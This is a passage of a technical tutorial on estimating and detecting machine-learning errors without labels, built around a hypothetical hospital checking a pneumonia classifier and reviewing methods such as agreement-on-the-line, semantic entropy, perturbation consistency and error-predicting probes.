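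Testing alone therefore can't establish such low rates. Engineers also have to rely on knowledge of how the system works, which is limited for neural networks, or add safeguards so that a single failure does no harm.

The limit also applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. Suppose B's 300 clean scans all came from its main scanner. The next year, 10% of scans come from a new portable machine, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of those. Even if its error rate on the main scanner is at most 1%, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. B needs a separate sample from the portable machine, as it would for any new region, and a new sample from every machine whenever A updates the network. Users of a commercial language model may have to repeat their tests even if they have changed nothing, because the provider may have replaced the model.

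### What disagreement proves without labels

When two copies disagree on a scan, at least one of them is wrong. If the copies have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree at rate D, then e₁ + e₂ is at least D, so their average error rate is at least D/2. B's average disagreement rate of 8.4% means its five copies have an average error rate of at least 4.2%.

B can raise this minimum slightly by using all five outputs together. On the 1,200 scans with a four-to-one split, at least one copy in five is wrong. On the 600 scans with a three-to-two split, at least two in five are wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least

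(1,200 × 0.2 + 600 × 0.4) / 10,000 = 4.8%.

This result requires only that each scan has one right answer, regardless of how unfamiliar the scans are or how A trained the copies. However, the result describes the average copy, so the installed one could be better or worse.

How often the copies agree does not put a useful upper limit on their average error rate. If the right answer to every scan were reversed, then with two classes every right output would become wrong and every wrong one right, but the copies would disagree exactly as often as before. The measured disagreement is therefore consistent with any average error rate from 4.8% to 95.2%. A rate of 95.2% is implausible for a classifier that worked well at hospital A, but B needs evidence other than disagreement to rule it out. High disagreement is enough reason for B to reject the classifier, but B would need further evidence to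 approve it even if disagreement were low.

### When disagreement equals error

In many experiments, the error rate is close to D. Nakkiran and Bansal found this for networks trained on separate sets of examples. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues built on that work and found that the two rates were also close when copies shared the same training data and differed only in the random seed. In one experiment, they trained 100 copies of an image classifier on 10,000 examples from CIFAR-10 under each of four conditions.

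| What differed between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training examples only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting values only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Across the paper's experiments, copies trained on the same examples typically had an error rate between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. If the same were true at B, a disagreement rate of 8.4% would suggest an error rate between 8.4% and 10.9%.

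Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over pairs of copies, if the copies' votes are calibrated. To see why, imagine that A could train an unlimited number of copies. For each scan, let q be the share of copies that output "pneumonia", and consider all the scans with the same q. Two random copies disagree on such a scan if one outputs "pneumonia" and the other "clear", which has probability

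q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The votes are calibrated if a share q of these scans show pneumonia. A random copy is wrong with probability 1 − q on the scans that show pneumonia and with probability q on the remaining share, 1 − q. Its error rate is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). If the votes are calibrated for every value of q, the error and disagreement rates are equal across all scans. The paper's proof covers any number of classes and requires calibration only on average over the classes.

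For example, suppose 90% of copies output "pneumonia" on each of a group of scans. If 90% of these scans really show pneumonia, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. But suppose the haze from B's scanner misleads the copies, and only 60% of the scans show pneumonia. The copies' outputs are the same, so the disagreement rate is still 0.18. The error rate is now

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

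In general, if r is the true share of pneumonias among scans with vote share q, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate by (q − r)(2q − 1). When the copies are evenly split, a random copy is wrong half the time whatever the value of r, which matches the disagreement rate. When the copies are unanimous, the disagreement rate is zero, so the estimate misses all of the errors. A given gap between q and r therefore distorts the estimate most on scans where the copies agree most.

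B can't test whether the votes are calibrated without labels, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting labels for this would defeat the purpose of their method. They suggest that calibration may be safe to assume on familiar inputs, but the evidence is mixed for unfamiliar ones. They tested networks on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, by training on one style and testing on the others. For pre-trained networks, the two rates were approximately equal except when training on photos and testing on cartoons or sketches, and when training on sketches and testing on photos.

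The method clearly fails on the ObjectNet results from D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of the photos but were wrong on 74.1%. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues question whether votes remain calibrated as disagreement increases. If they don't, the method would be least dependable when disagreement suggests that something is wrong.

### Agreement-on-the-line

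*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't require calibrated votes. It builds on an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that if you plot many networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. This line could be used to predict a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data, but drawing it requires labels for both kinds of data.

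Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Hospital B could apply their method as follows:

1. Collect several networks that A trained for the task and measure their accuracy on labelled scans from A.
2. For each pair of networks, measure the agreement rate on A's scans and on B's.
3. Convert every rate with the *probit* function, which gives the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This makes the points lie closer to a straight line.
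4. Plot each pair's agreement at B against its agreement at A, fit a line, and check that the points lie close to it.
5. Use the line to convert each network's accuracy at A into an estimate for B.

Suppose the points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.13, and the installed copy is right on 96% of A's scans. The probit of 96% is 1.75, and 0.8 × 1.75 − 0.13 = 1.27, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of about 90% at B, or an error rate of about 10%.

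A more elaborate version also uses each network's own agreement at B. For every pair, it takes their agreement at B and adds the difference between their average accuracy and their agreement at A, multiplied by the slope. Two copies with 96% accuracy and 97% agreement at A, and 91.6% agreement at B, give

1.38 + 0.8 × (1.75 − 1.88) = 1.28,

which again corresponds to about 90%. This is an estimate of the pair's average accuracy. With at least three networks, there are enough pairs to solve for each network's accuracy separately.

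The five retrained copies probably wouldn't be enough to find the slope. They are likely to have nearly the same accuracy, so the points for their ten pairs would lie close together, and many different lines would fit them. B also needs some weaker networks, and A could supply *checkpoints*, which are versions of the network saved at different stages of training. Baek and colleagues tested this with checkpoints from a single training run, and their estimates were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points on one set of unfamiliar photos and 3.61 on another.

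### How well the line works

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 datasets, and the table gives some of their results. R² measures how close the agreement points are to a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The last two columns compare the more elaborate version of their method with using the agreement rate itself as an estimate of accuracy.

| Unfamiliar data | R² for agreement | Average error of the line method | Average error of using agreement alone |
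|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photos | 0.997 | 1.11 points | 5.98 points |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photos | 0.996 | 3.93 points | 5.42 points |
| CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 points | 3.47 points |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.995 | 1.30 points | 8.99 points |
| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 points | 6.79 points |
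| Photos from new wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 points | 7.35 points |

The two failures at the bottom have a low R², so a user would have had a warning. This is an advantage over methods that give no sign when they fail. But Baek and colleagues overstate the accuracy of the successful cases when they say that the average error is at most 2 points wherever agreement follows a line. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, yet the average error was 3.93 points. The slope was 0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy, so checking that agreement follows a line doesn't show that accuracy follows the same one.

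The most relevant failure for B is on Camelyon17, where the slides come from different hospitals. An average estimation error of 5 or 6 points is large when the error rate being estimated is 10% or 16%.

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied the method mathematically, using simplified two-layer networks with a random, untrained first layer and a numerical output. They proved that disagreement and error can follow lines with the same slope but different intercepts, so an estimate can be biased even when the slope is correct. They also found that there may be no line if the networks have too few units relative to the number of training examples. Disagreement also does not follow a line when the networks share the same random first layer but learn from different examples.

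They also point out that disagreement, like any estimate based only on outputs, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot reflect a change in how images relate to diagnoses. If B records pneumonia by a different standard from A's, every label-free estimate stays the same, but the true error rate could be very different.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, disagreement followed a linear trend on Camelyon17 and on artificially corrupted photos, but error showed no clear linear trend. Baek and colleagues found that neither agreement nor accuracy followed a linear trend on Camelyon17. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues used much simpler networks and smaller image crops. Still, their result suggests that the method can give a wrong estimate even when it passes its own check.

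### Estimates from confidence and other outputs

Several other estimators need only one network. *Average thresholded confidence* finds a confidence threshold such that the share of A's scans above it equals the network's accuracy at A. The share of B's scans above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy at B. Suppose the network is right on 96% of A's scans, and 96% of A's scans have a confidence above, say, 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70, and if 89% of B's scans exceed it, the estimated error rate at B is 11%.

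This works if confidence falls along with accuracy, but that isn't guaranteed on unfamiliar inputs. In an extreme case, the network might output its constant solution, "clear" with a confidence of 0.9, for every scan from B. All the scans would be above the threshold, so the method would estimate 100% accuracy even though the network missed every case of pneumonia.

A related method uses the drop in average confidence from A to B to estimate the drop in accuracy. Another compares how often each output occurs at B with how often each label occurred at A, and treats a large difference as a sign of errors. The second method could mislead B if pneumonia is more common there than at A, because the network would then output "pneumonia" more often even if it made no mistakes.

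*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained networks and 29 unfamiliar datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the networks by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The method based on agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 photos with artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had often used.

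Natural changes were harder, and the two medical datasets were among the hardest. The correlation for the agreement method was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, so the networks it rated highest tended to be the least accurate. The CheXpert test set contained only women who were ill. This may help explain the CheXpert result, because networks that output "healthy" too often would do badly on this group but could still agree with each other.

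One method, which measures how far apart the features of the predicted classes are, did well on both medical datasets, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.78. But its correlation was −0.85 on a dataset of online comments classified as toxic or not, so B couldn't have known in advance that the method would suit chest scans.

Yu and colleagues suggest that many of these failures occur because networks are overconfident about particular groups. In one of their datasets, nearly all the blond people in the training photos were women. The networks learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently classified blond men as not blond. The methods worked much better when the researchers tested them separately on each class of PACS, where there was no such misleading association.

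A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the error rate. The agreement method had a rank correlation of 0.97 on ObjectNet, where D'Amour and colleagues' copies disagreed far less often than they were wrong. B could use such a method to choose the better of two networks and still greatly underestimate how often that network fails.

### Language and multimodal models

Language models create an extra difficulty because copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model may remain so similar that they make the same errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: random starting values for the final layer, different orderings of the training examples, and different subsets of them. Only random starting values reliably made agreement and accuracy follow the same line. With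 the other two, the copies agreed too often on unfamiliar inputs.

In a test on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true value when the final layers started from random values, and by 37% when only the order of examples varied. Hospital B should therefore ask A what the seed changed. If A adapted all five copies from the same pre-trained network and varied only the order of the scans, their agreement could be misleadingly high.

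The paper also combined copies of different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The models were trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and then tested on questions about Reddit posts. The line method's estimates were off by an average of 3.6%, compared with 19% for thresholded confidence. However, these models are now old, the method was unreliable for pre-trained models that had no further training for the task, and the paper did not test long written answers. Its results therefore give little support for using the method on a chatbot that answers open questions.

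*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave eye charts to four commercial models that process both images and text, and asked which way each symbol pointed. It tested eight combinations of model and mode, and compared the answers from each with the majority answer of a group. For each combination, the rate of agreement with the majority was very close to accuracy. One version of GPT agreed with the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while a version of Gemini agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. Across the eight combinations, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.998.

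The method worked because the majority was correct on most charts, so its answers were almost as good as labels. If the majority were wrong, a model that made the same errors would get a high score. The study warns about a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models tended to answer "right" whatever the chart showed, so their agreement matched their accuracy on this chart because that answer happened to be correct. On a chart with every symbol pointing left, the same tendency could make them agree on wrong answers.

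*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also argues for evidence from outside the network under test. According to the paper, estimators based only on that network's outputs become less reliable on unfamiliar data because those outputs are biased. Its method adds a large, broadly trained model as a second source of information. For B, a network trained on other hospitals' scans might help because it would be less likely to share errors specific to A's data. But it could still share other errors, such as mistaking the haze for fluid.

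### Choosing a method for hospital B

Hospital B now has several results for the same 10,000 scans.

| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random labelled scans | 16% error, interval 12% to 20% | The labels are right |
| Lower limit from the five copies' outputs | At least 4.8% error on average | Each scan has one right answer |
| Disagreement rate as an estimate | 8.4% error | The copies' votes are calibrated at B |
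| Agreement-on-the-line | About 10% error | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |
| Thresholded confidence | 11% error | Confidence falls along with accuracy |

Three label-free methods give similar estimates, between 8.4% and 11%, but their agreement does not confirm them. If the haze makes every copy confidently output "pneumonia", all three estimates will be lower. B should rely on the labelled sample, which gives a higher error rate.

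The sample can also show why the other estimates are too low. About 246 of the 300 labelled scans should be ones on which all five copies agreed. If 30 of the installed copy's 48 errors are on those scans, the other copies made the same 30 errors, so disagreement could not have revealed them.

If B can get labels for only a few scans, it should still get them before relying on a label-free estimate. Suppose B believes the error rate is 8.4% when it is really 16%. A random sample of 100 labeled scans would have about a 75% chance of containing enough errors to reject the 8.4% figure at the usual 95% confidence level, and a sample of 300 about a 98% chance.

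Even without labels, B can use the lower limit on the average error rate. If B could tolerate an average of no more than 3%, the lower limit of 4.8% would be enough to reject these copies as a group. B could also use agreement-on-the-line to compare candidate networks, provided that their agreement follows a line, but should treat the ranking as provisional because of the reversed rankings on the medical datasets.

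Label-free methods are more useful for monitoring once B has a labelled sample to compare against. B can calculate the disagreement rate every month with little effort. If it rises from 8.4% to 15%, something about the scans has probably changed, and the radiologists should label a new sample. Even if it stays at 8.4%, they should label some scans at regular intervals, because a new fault that affects all five copies in the same way may not change the rate.

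## Judging a single output by its consistency

An error rate describes hospital B's scans as a whole, but a radiologist has to decide about one patient at a time, so B needs a score for each output. A simple score is high if the five copies all agree on a scan and low if they don't.

In B's labelled sample, the installed copy was wrong on 30 of the 246 scans where the copies agreed (12%) and on 18 of the 54 where they disagreed (33%). Errors were nearly three times as likely when the copies disagreed, but the score's AUROC is only 0.62 because most of the errors were on scans where the copies agreed.

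The installed copy already reports a confidence for every scan without extra computation. Running the other four is worthwhile only if their outputs help B find errors that the confidence alone would not reveal.

### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* combines separately trained networks, such as B's five copies, by averaging their confidences. Ensembles were already commonly used to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using them to measure uncertainty. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) then compared many uncertainty methods under distribution shift. According to a later summary of this literature, ensembles were less overconfident on shifted data than the alternatives.

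That summary comes from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022). The paper questioned many researchers' assumption that the advantage came from the networks' greater disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

To test this, Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class confidences, which is 0 for a network that is certain and 0.5 for one that is evenly split between two classes. With this measure,

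uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the networks + diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the networks' confidences, added up over the classes.

Suppose four of B's five copies give "pneumonia" a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.4. Their average confidence is 0.8. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.32, which is the sum of the copies' average uncertainty (0.24) and their diversity (0.08). On another scan, all five copies give 0.8. The ensemble's uncertainty is again 0.32, but its diversity is zero.

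Abe and colleagues tested whether diversity, the disagreement among an ensemble's networks, is a sign of unfamiliarity separate from the networks' individual uncertainty. Across 13 ensembles of five networks, diversity was higher on unfamiliar images overall, but it was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average uncertainty. The networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images because each was less certain, and one network's confidence would already have shown much of that uncertainty.

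They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network. Both had an average squared error of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 photos and 0.210 on newly collected photos of the same classes. The ensemble and the larger network improved on a single small network for mostly the same photos, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 photos and 0.76 on the new ones. More generally, an ensemble's accuracy on unfamiliar images was about what one would predict for a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

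All the unfamiliar images in this study belonged to classes from training, so it provides little evidence about conditions absent from training, such as a collapsed lung. Abe and colleagues also accept that ensembles improve on their members, and that it isn't always easy to train a single network to match an ensemble. B has five copies and no larger network, so it should average the copies' outputs. The squared error of that average is lower than the copies' mean squared error by exactly the diversity, which is 0.08 in the example whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

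### Semantic entropy

A language model can serve as its own ensemble if it answers the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect *confabulations*, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein mutation, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

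Their method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question, with the model's randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more meanings.

In the simplest version, the probability p of each meaning is the share of answers in its group, and the entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over the groups. Suppose six of ten answers have one meaning, three have another and one has a third. The *semantic entropy* is

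−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether they are all right or all wrong.

Without the grouping, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers, so a model that always named the capital of France correctly could look very uncertain.

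Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. They also adapted semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This also detected false claims better than asking the model directly.

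### What semantic entropy misses

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. It also compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so the order of the answers can determine whether near-equivalent ones, such as drug doses of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 mg, are grouped together.

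Better grouping would not help with errors that every sample repeats, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not designed for these. Such errors limit the AUROC. Suppose all ten samples agree for 30% of a model's wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. Even if every other wrong answer had higher entropy than every right answer, the AUROC could not exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.82, counting ties as half. The same limit applies to any score based only on differences between samples.

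The models in these tests are now old. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking a model about its own answer seemed to work better for larger models, so the advantage of semantic entropy may have shrunk since.

### Small changes to an image

Image classifiers allow a direct comparison between consistency and ordinary confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six slight changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, added noise, blur, and JPEG compression. They recorded how often the network's output stayed the same and how much its confidence changed, then averaged the two into a consistency score.

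Suppose a network gives the same output for one of B's scans after five of the six changes, and its confidence shifts by 0.04 on average. The score is 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.90.

Across 201 evaluations on ordinary images, this score was worse than plain confidence at detecting errors in every family of networks.

| Networks | Evaluations | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency score |
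|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with pre-trained features | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers with pre-trained features | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen different designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

The deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) for the convolutional networks in the first row. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute, because the network had to process each image seven times.

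Kalita and Singh tested how well consistency detects errors among outputs with a confidence of 0.90 or more. How often the network kept its output predicted these errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. The full consistency score reached 0.692, below the 0.773 of the *margin*, which is the gap between the two highest raw scores.

Averaging did better than counting changes, as it did for ensembles. For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original image alone. The small ensembles in the last row gained almost nothing from averaging (0.854, compared with 0.851 for one member), but their members differed only in the last layer, so they varied much less than networks trained separately.

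### Why confidence already contains most of the information

Kalita and Singh explain their result with an inequality. Suppose a scan has raw scores of 3 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "clear", so the margin is 2. Blurring the scan lowers the "pneumonia" score by a and raises the "clear" score by b. The output can flip only if a + b is at least 2. The overall size of the change is √(a² + b²), and a + b is never more than √2 times that size. A flip therefore requires

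margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in raw scores.

Here the change must have a size of at least 2/√2 = 1.41. The same inequality holds for any number of classes.

Whether an output flips depends on its margin and on how far the raw scores move. The network's original output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if the scores move further on wrong outputs than on right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found that the size of the movement had an AUROC of only 0.515 for detecting errors. On ordinary images, the outputs that flip mostly have small margins, so confidence would already have ranked them low.

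### A guarantee against flips

The inequality also provides a test for whether an output will survive the six changes. B could set it up with 1,000 of its own unlabelled scans:

1. Make the six changes to each scan, find the largest change in raw scores, and multiply it by √2.
2. Sort the 1,000 results and use the 951st smallest as a threshold.
3. Certify a new scan if its margin is above the threshold.

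By the inequality, a certified scan can flip only if its own result from step 1 would exceed the threshold. If the new scan comes from the same distribution as the 1,000, the chance of this is at most 5%, so the chance that a scan is certified and then flips is also at most 5%. Certifying a scan takes only one pass through the network and requires no labels.

The limit held in all 84 evaluations of this method. On average, the test certified 23.2% of images. In the worst evaluation, 0.3% of images were certified and then flipped.

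The guarantee is that at most 5% of all scans will be certified and then flip. The share of certified scans that flip could be higher. On CIFAR-10, the test certified just 1.2% of images for the convolutional networks, so the 5% limit would have held even if every certified image had flipped.

It also covers only these six changes, and it can fail if the new scans come from a different distribution. For example, a threshold set using hospital A's scans would come with no guarantee at hospital B.

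Certification does not guarantee that an output is correct. In the experiments, 98.9% of certified outputs were correct, compared with 82.6% of the others, because outputs with large margins are usually correct on familiar images. If the haze from B's scanner gives wrong outputs large margins, the test will certify them too.

### When confidence is misled

Consistency did help when something had corrupted the confidence. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 photos with 19 kinds of artificial damage. On the four kinds of noise, the consistency score had a higher AUROC than the margin, by 0.05 to 0.11. On blurred photos its AUROC was about 0.04 lower, and over all kinds of damage together the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence.

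Noise had made the networks very overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring a noisy photo removes some of the noise, so an output that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone reached an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy photos, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

To combine consistency with confidence, an engineer has to know how much weight to give each. Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score on labelled examples and measured how much it improved on confidence alone for noisy photos.

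| Labelled examples used to fit the combined score | Gain in AUROC on noisy photos |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other damage, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Undamaged photos | 0.009 |

The gain almost disappeared when the examples contained no noise. For blurred photos, a combined score fitted on other kinds of damage was 0.046 worse than confidence alone. B might learn from its 300 labelled scans how outputs change when software reduces the haze, but that would not prepare it for a fault that first appears next year.

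Consistency outperformed confidence by the most on adversarially altered images. Kalita and Singh measured how well each score separated altered images from ordinary ones. For the smallest alterations, the AUROC was 0.83 for consistency and 0.37 for confidence. Confidence did worse than chance because the attack had made the networks very confident in the wrong class.

An attacker who knows about the check can also make the altered image stable. Doing so reduced the AUROC of consistency to 0.09 for medium-sized alterations, so the altered images were usually more consistent than ordinary ones. But only 6% of these attacks still changed the output, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks. Kalita and Singh tried only one such strategy and do not claim that their method is secure.

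Consistency was no better than confidence at recognising photos of new classes. For photos of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.841 for consistency and 0.890 for confidence. A version of consistency based only on adding noise scored 0.910, slightly better than confidence, but Kalita and Singh had not predicted that.

Their medical images show that a high consistency score can be misleading. On retinal scans, one network kept the same output after 91% of the changes but was right on only 63% of the scans. The 91% was slightly inflated because the rotation had no effect on these tiny images. The main problem was a disease that was rare in training, which the network missed on 88% of the scans that showed it. Its wrong outputs on those scans were as stable as its other outputs.

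### Agents that disagree with themselves

The evidence favours consistency more for AI agents, partly because the alternative is weaker. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 questions to agents based on four models. Each question required combining facts from several documents, which the agents could search and read. Each agent attempted every question ten times. Mehta called an agent's behaviour on a question consistent if the ten attempts used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used at least four.

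| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

The best consistency measures detected wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78. Mehta also asked three of the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. On a smaller set of questions, these ratings had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55, while consistency scored between 0.65 and 0.74. The ratings barely predicted wrong answers, so this was an easier comparison for consistency than Kalita and Singh's, which used a good measure of confidence. Mehta did not test the probabilities that the agents calculate for their tokens, which may differ from the confidence they state.

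Consistency and correctness are related partly because easy questions produce both. After allowing for difficulty, the relation remained for three models but vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers were mostly consistent and correct. Claude also had the lowest AUROC, 0.62. About 61% of its errors came with consistent behaviour, compared with 25% for Llama. A model that becomes more consistent may make fewer errors, but a consistency check can miss a larger share of those that remain.

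On the hardest questions, the relation appeared to reverse. Mehta classified 36 questions as hard because the four models together were right on fewer than 40% of runs. On these questions, three of the models were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate when they behaved consistently than when they behaved inconsistently. The four models behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong.

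About 30% of those 52 were scoring mistakes. For example, the program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule based on shared words, accuracy was 9 to 16 points higher for all four models when their behaviour was consistent, so the scoring method had caused the reversal.

Roughly 36 of the 61 answers were still actually wrong, according to the one person who checked them. That number is partly due to how Mehta chose the hard questions, since any group of questions that the models usually get wrong will contain many wrong answers, consistent or not. The comparisons are also small, with 9 to 20 consistent cases per model. They show that consistency gives little reassurance on hard questions, but they don't establish that it is a bad sign. A user who doesn't know the answer may also be unable to tell which questions are hard.

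Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to between 87% and 88% for three models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. A majority vote of three runs helped less, adding at most 2 points to any model's accuracy, because an early wrong step often led several runs to the same wrong answer.

At first, more than 99% of Gemini's runs were identical, because the temperature setting had no effect unless Mehta also changed another setting. A tester who missed this would have recorded almost perfect consistency, which would not have helped them tell which answers to trust.

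### Probes trained to predict errors

Repeated runs take a lot of computation, so many researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts whether a language model's answer is right from the language model's internal activations as it writes. This needs only one run per answer, but the probe has to be trained on labelled examples, and it may later be used on inputs unlike them.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they work on questions unlike their training data. They kept the test questions the same and trained the probes on data that was less and less like those questions. They measured performance with the *prediction-rejection ratio*, which describes how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the lowest-scoring answers. The ratio is 1 if the worst answers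 are discarded first, 0 if the order is random, and negative if the order is worse than random.

The table shows the results for one of the more robust probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
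| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The probability that the model assigned to its own sequence of words is a much simpler score and requires no training. It reached 0.57 on the short answers. When the probes were trained on other datasets, only one type of probe on one model beat it, and only by 0.02. On long answers, this probability was no better than chance, and the probes were close to chance when their training data differed from the test data.

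The simple score's 0.57 is the same in every row because the questions and the language model never change. The experiment made the questions unfamiliar to the probe, but not necessarily to the language model, so the 0.57 doesn't show that the simple score is reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Design choices that made little difference on familiar data had large effects on unfamiliar data. When the training and test data matched, a probe that read the model's last layer scored 0.54, not far below the 0.63 for the middle layer. When the training data came from several datasets for a different task, the last-layer probe fell to −0.14, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.35.

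Stacey and colleagues found that the internal numbers still contain information about errors on unfamiliar data, because a new probe trained on that data works reasonably well. However, the numbers relate to correctness differently there, so a probe trained on familiar data predicts correctness less reliably. For long answers, the results also depended on who judged correctness. When another language model judged the answers, the same probe scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on unfamiliar data, which is better than chance but weak.

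They also built a score that relies on the probe for familiar inputs and more on the word-sequence probability as inputs become less familiar. On short answers, it scored 0.66 when the training and test data matched and never fell below 0.57 for Llama. On long answers, it stayed close to chance when the training and test data differed, because the word-sequence probability was also no better than chance.

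## Errors that every run repeats

A score based on repeated runs or retrained copies can flag a wrong output only if some of the other outputs differ from it. We can see how much such scores can miss by splitting a system's error into a part that varies between outputs and a part that all outputs share.

### Splitting the error

Suppose a system's output is a number f and the right answer is y. If m is the average output over many runs, then

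average of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (f − m)².

The left side is the mean squared error. The first term on the right is the *squared bias*, the error that remains in the average output. The second is the *variance*, which measures how far the outputs scatter around their average.

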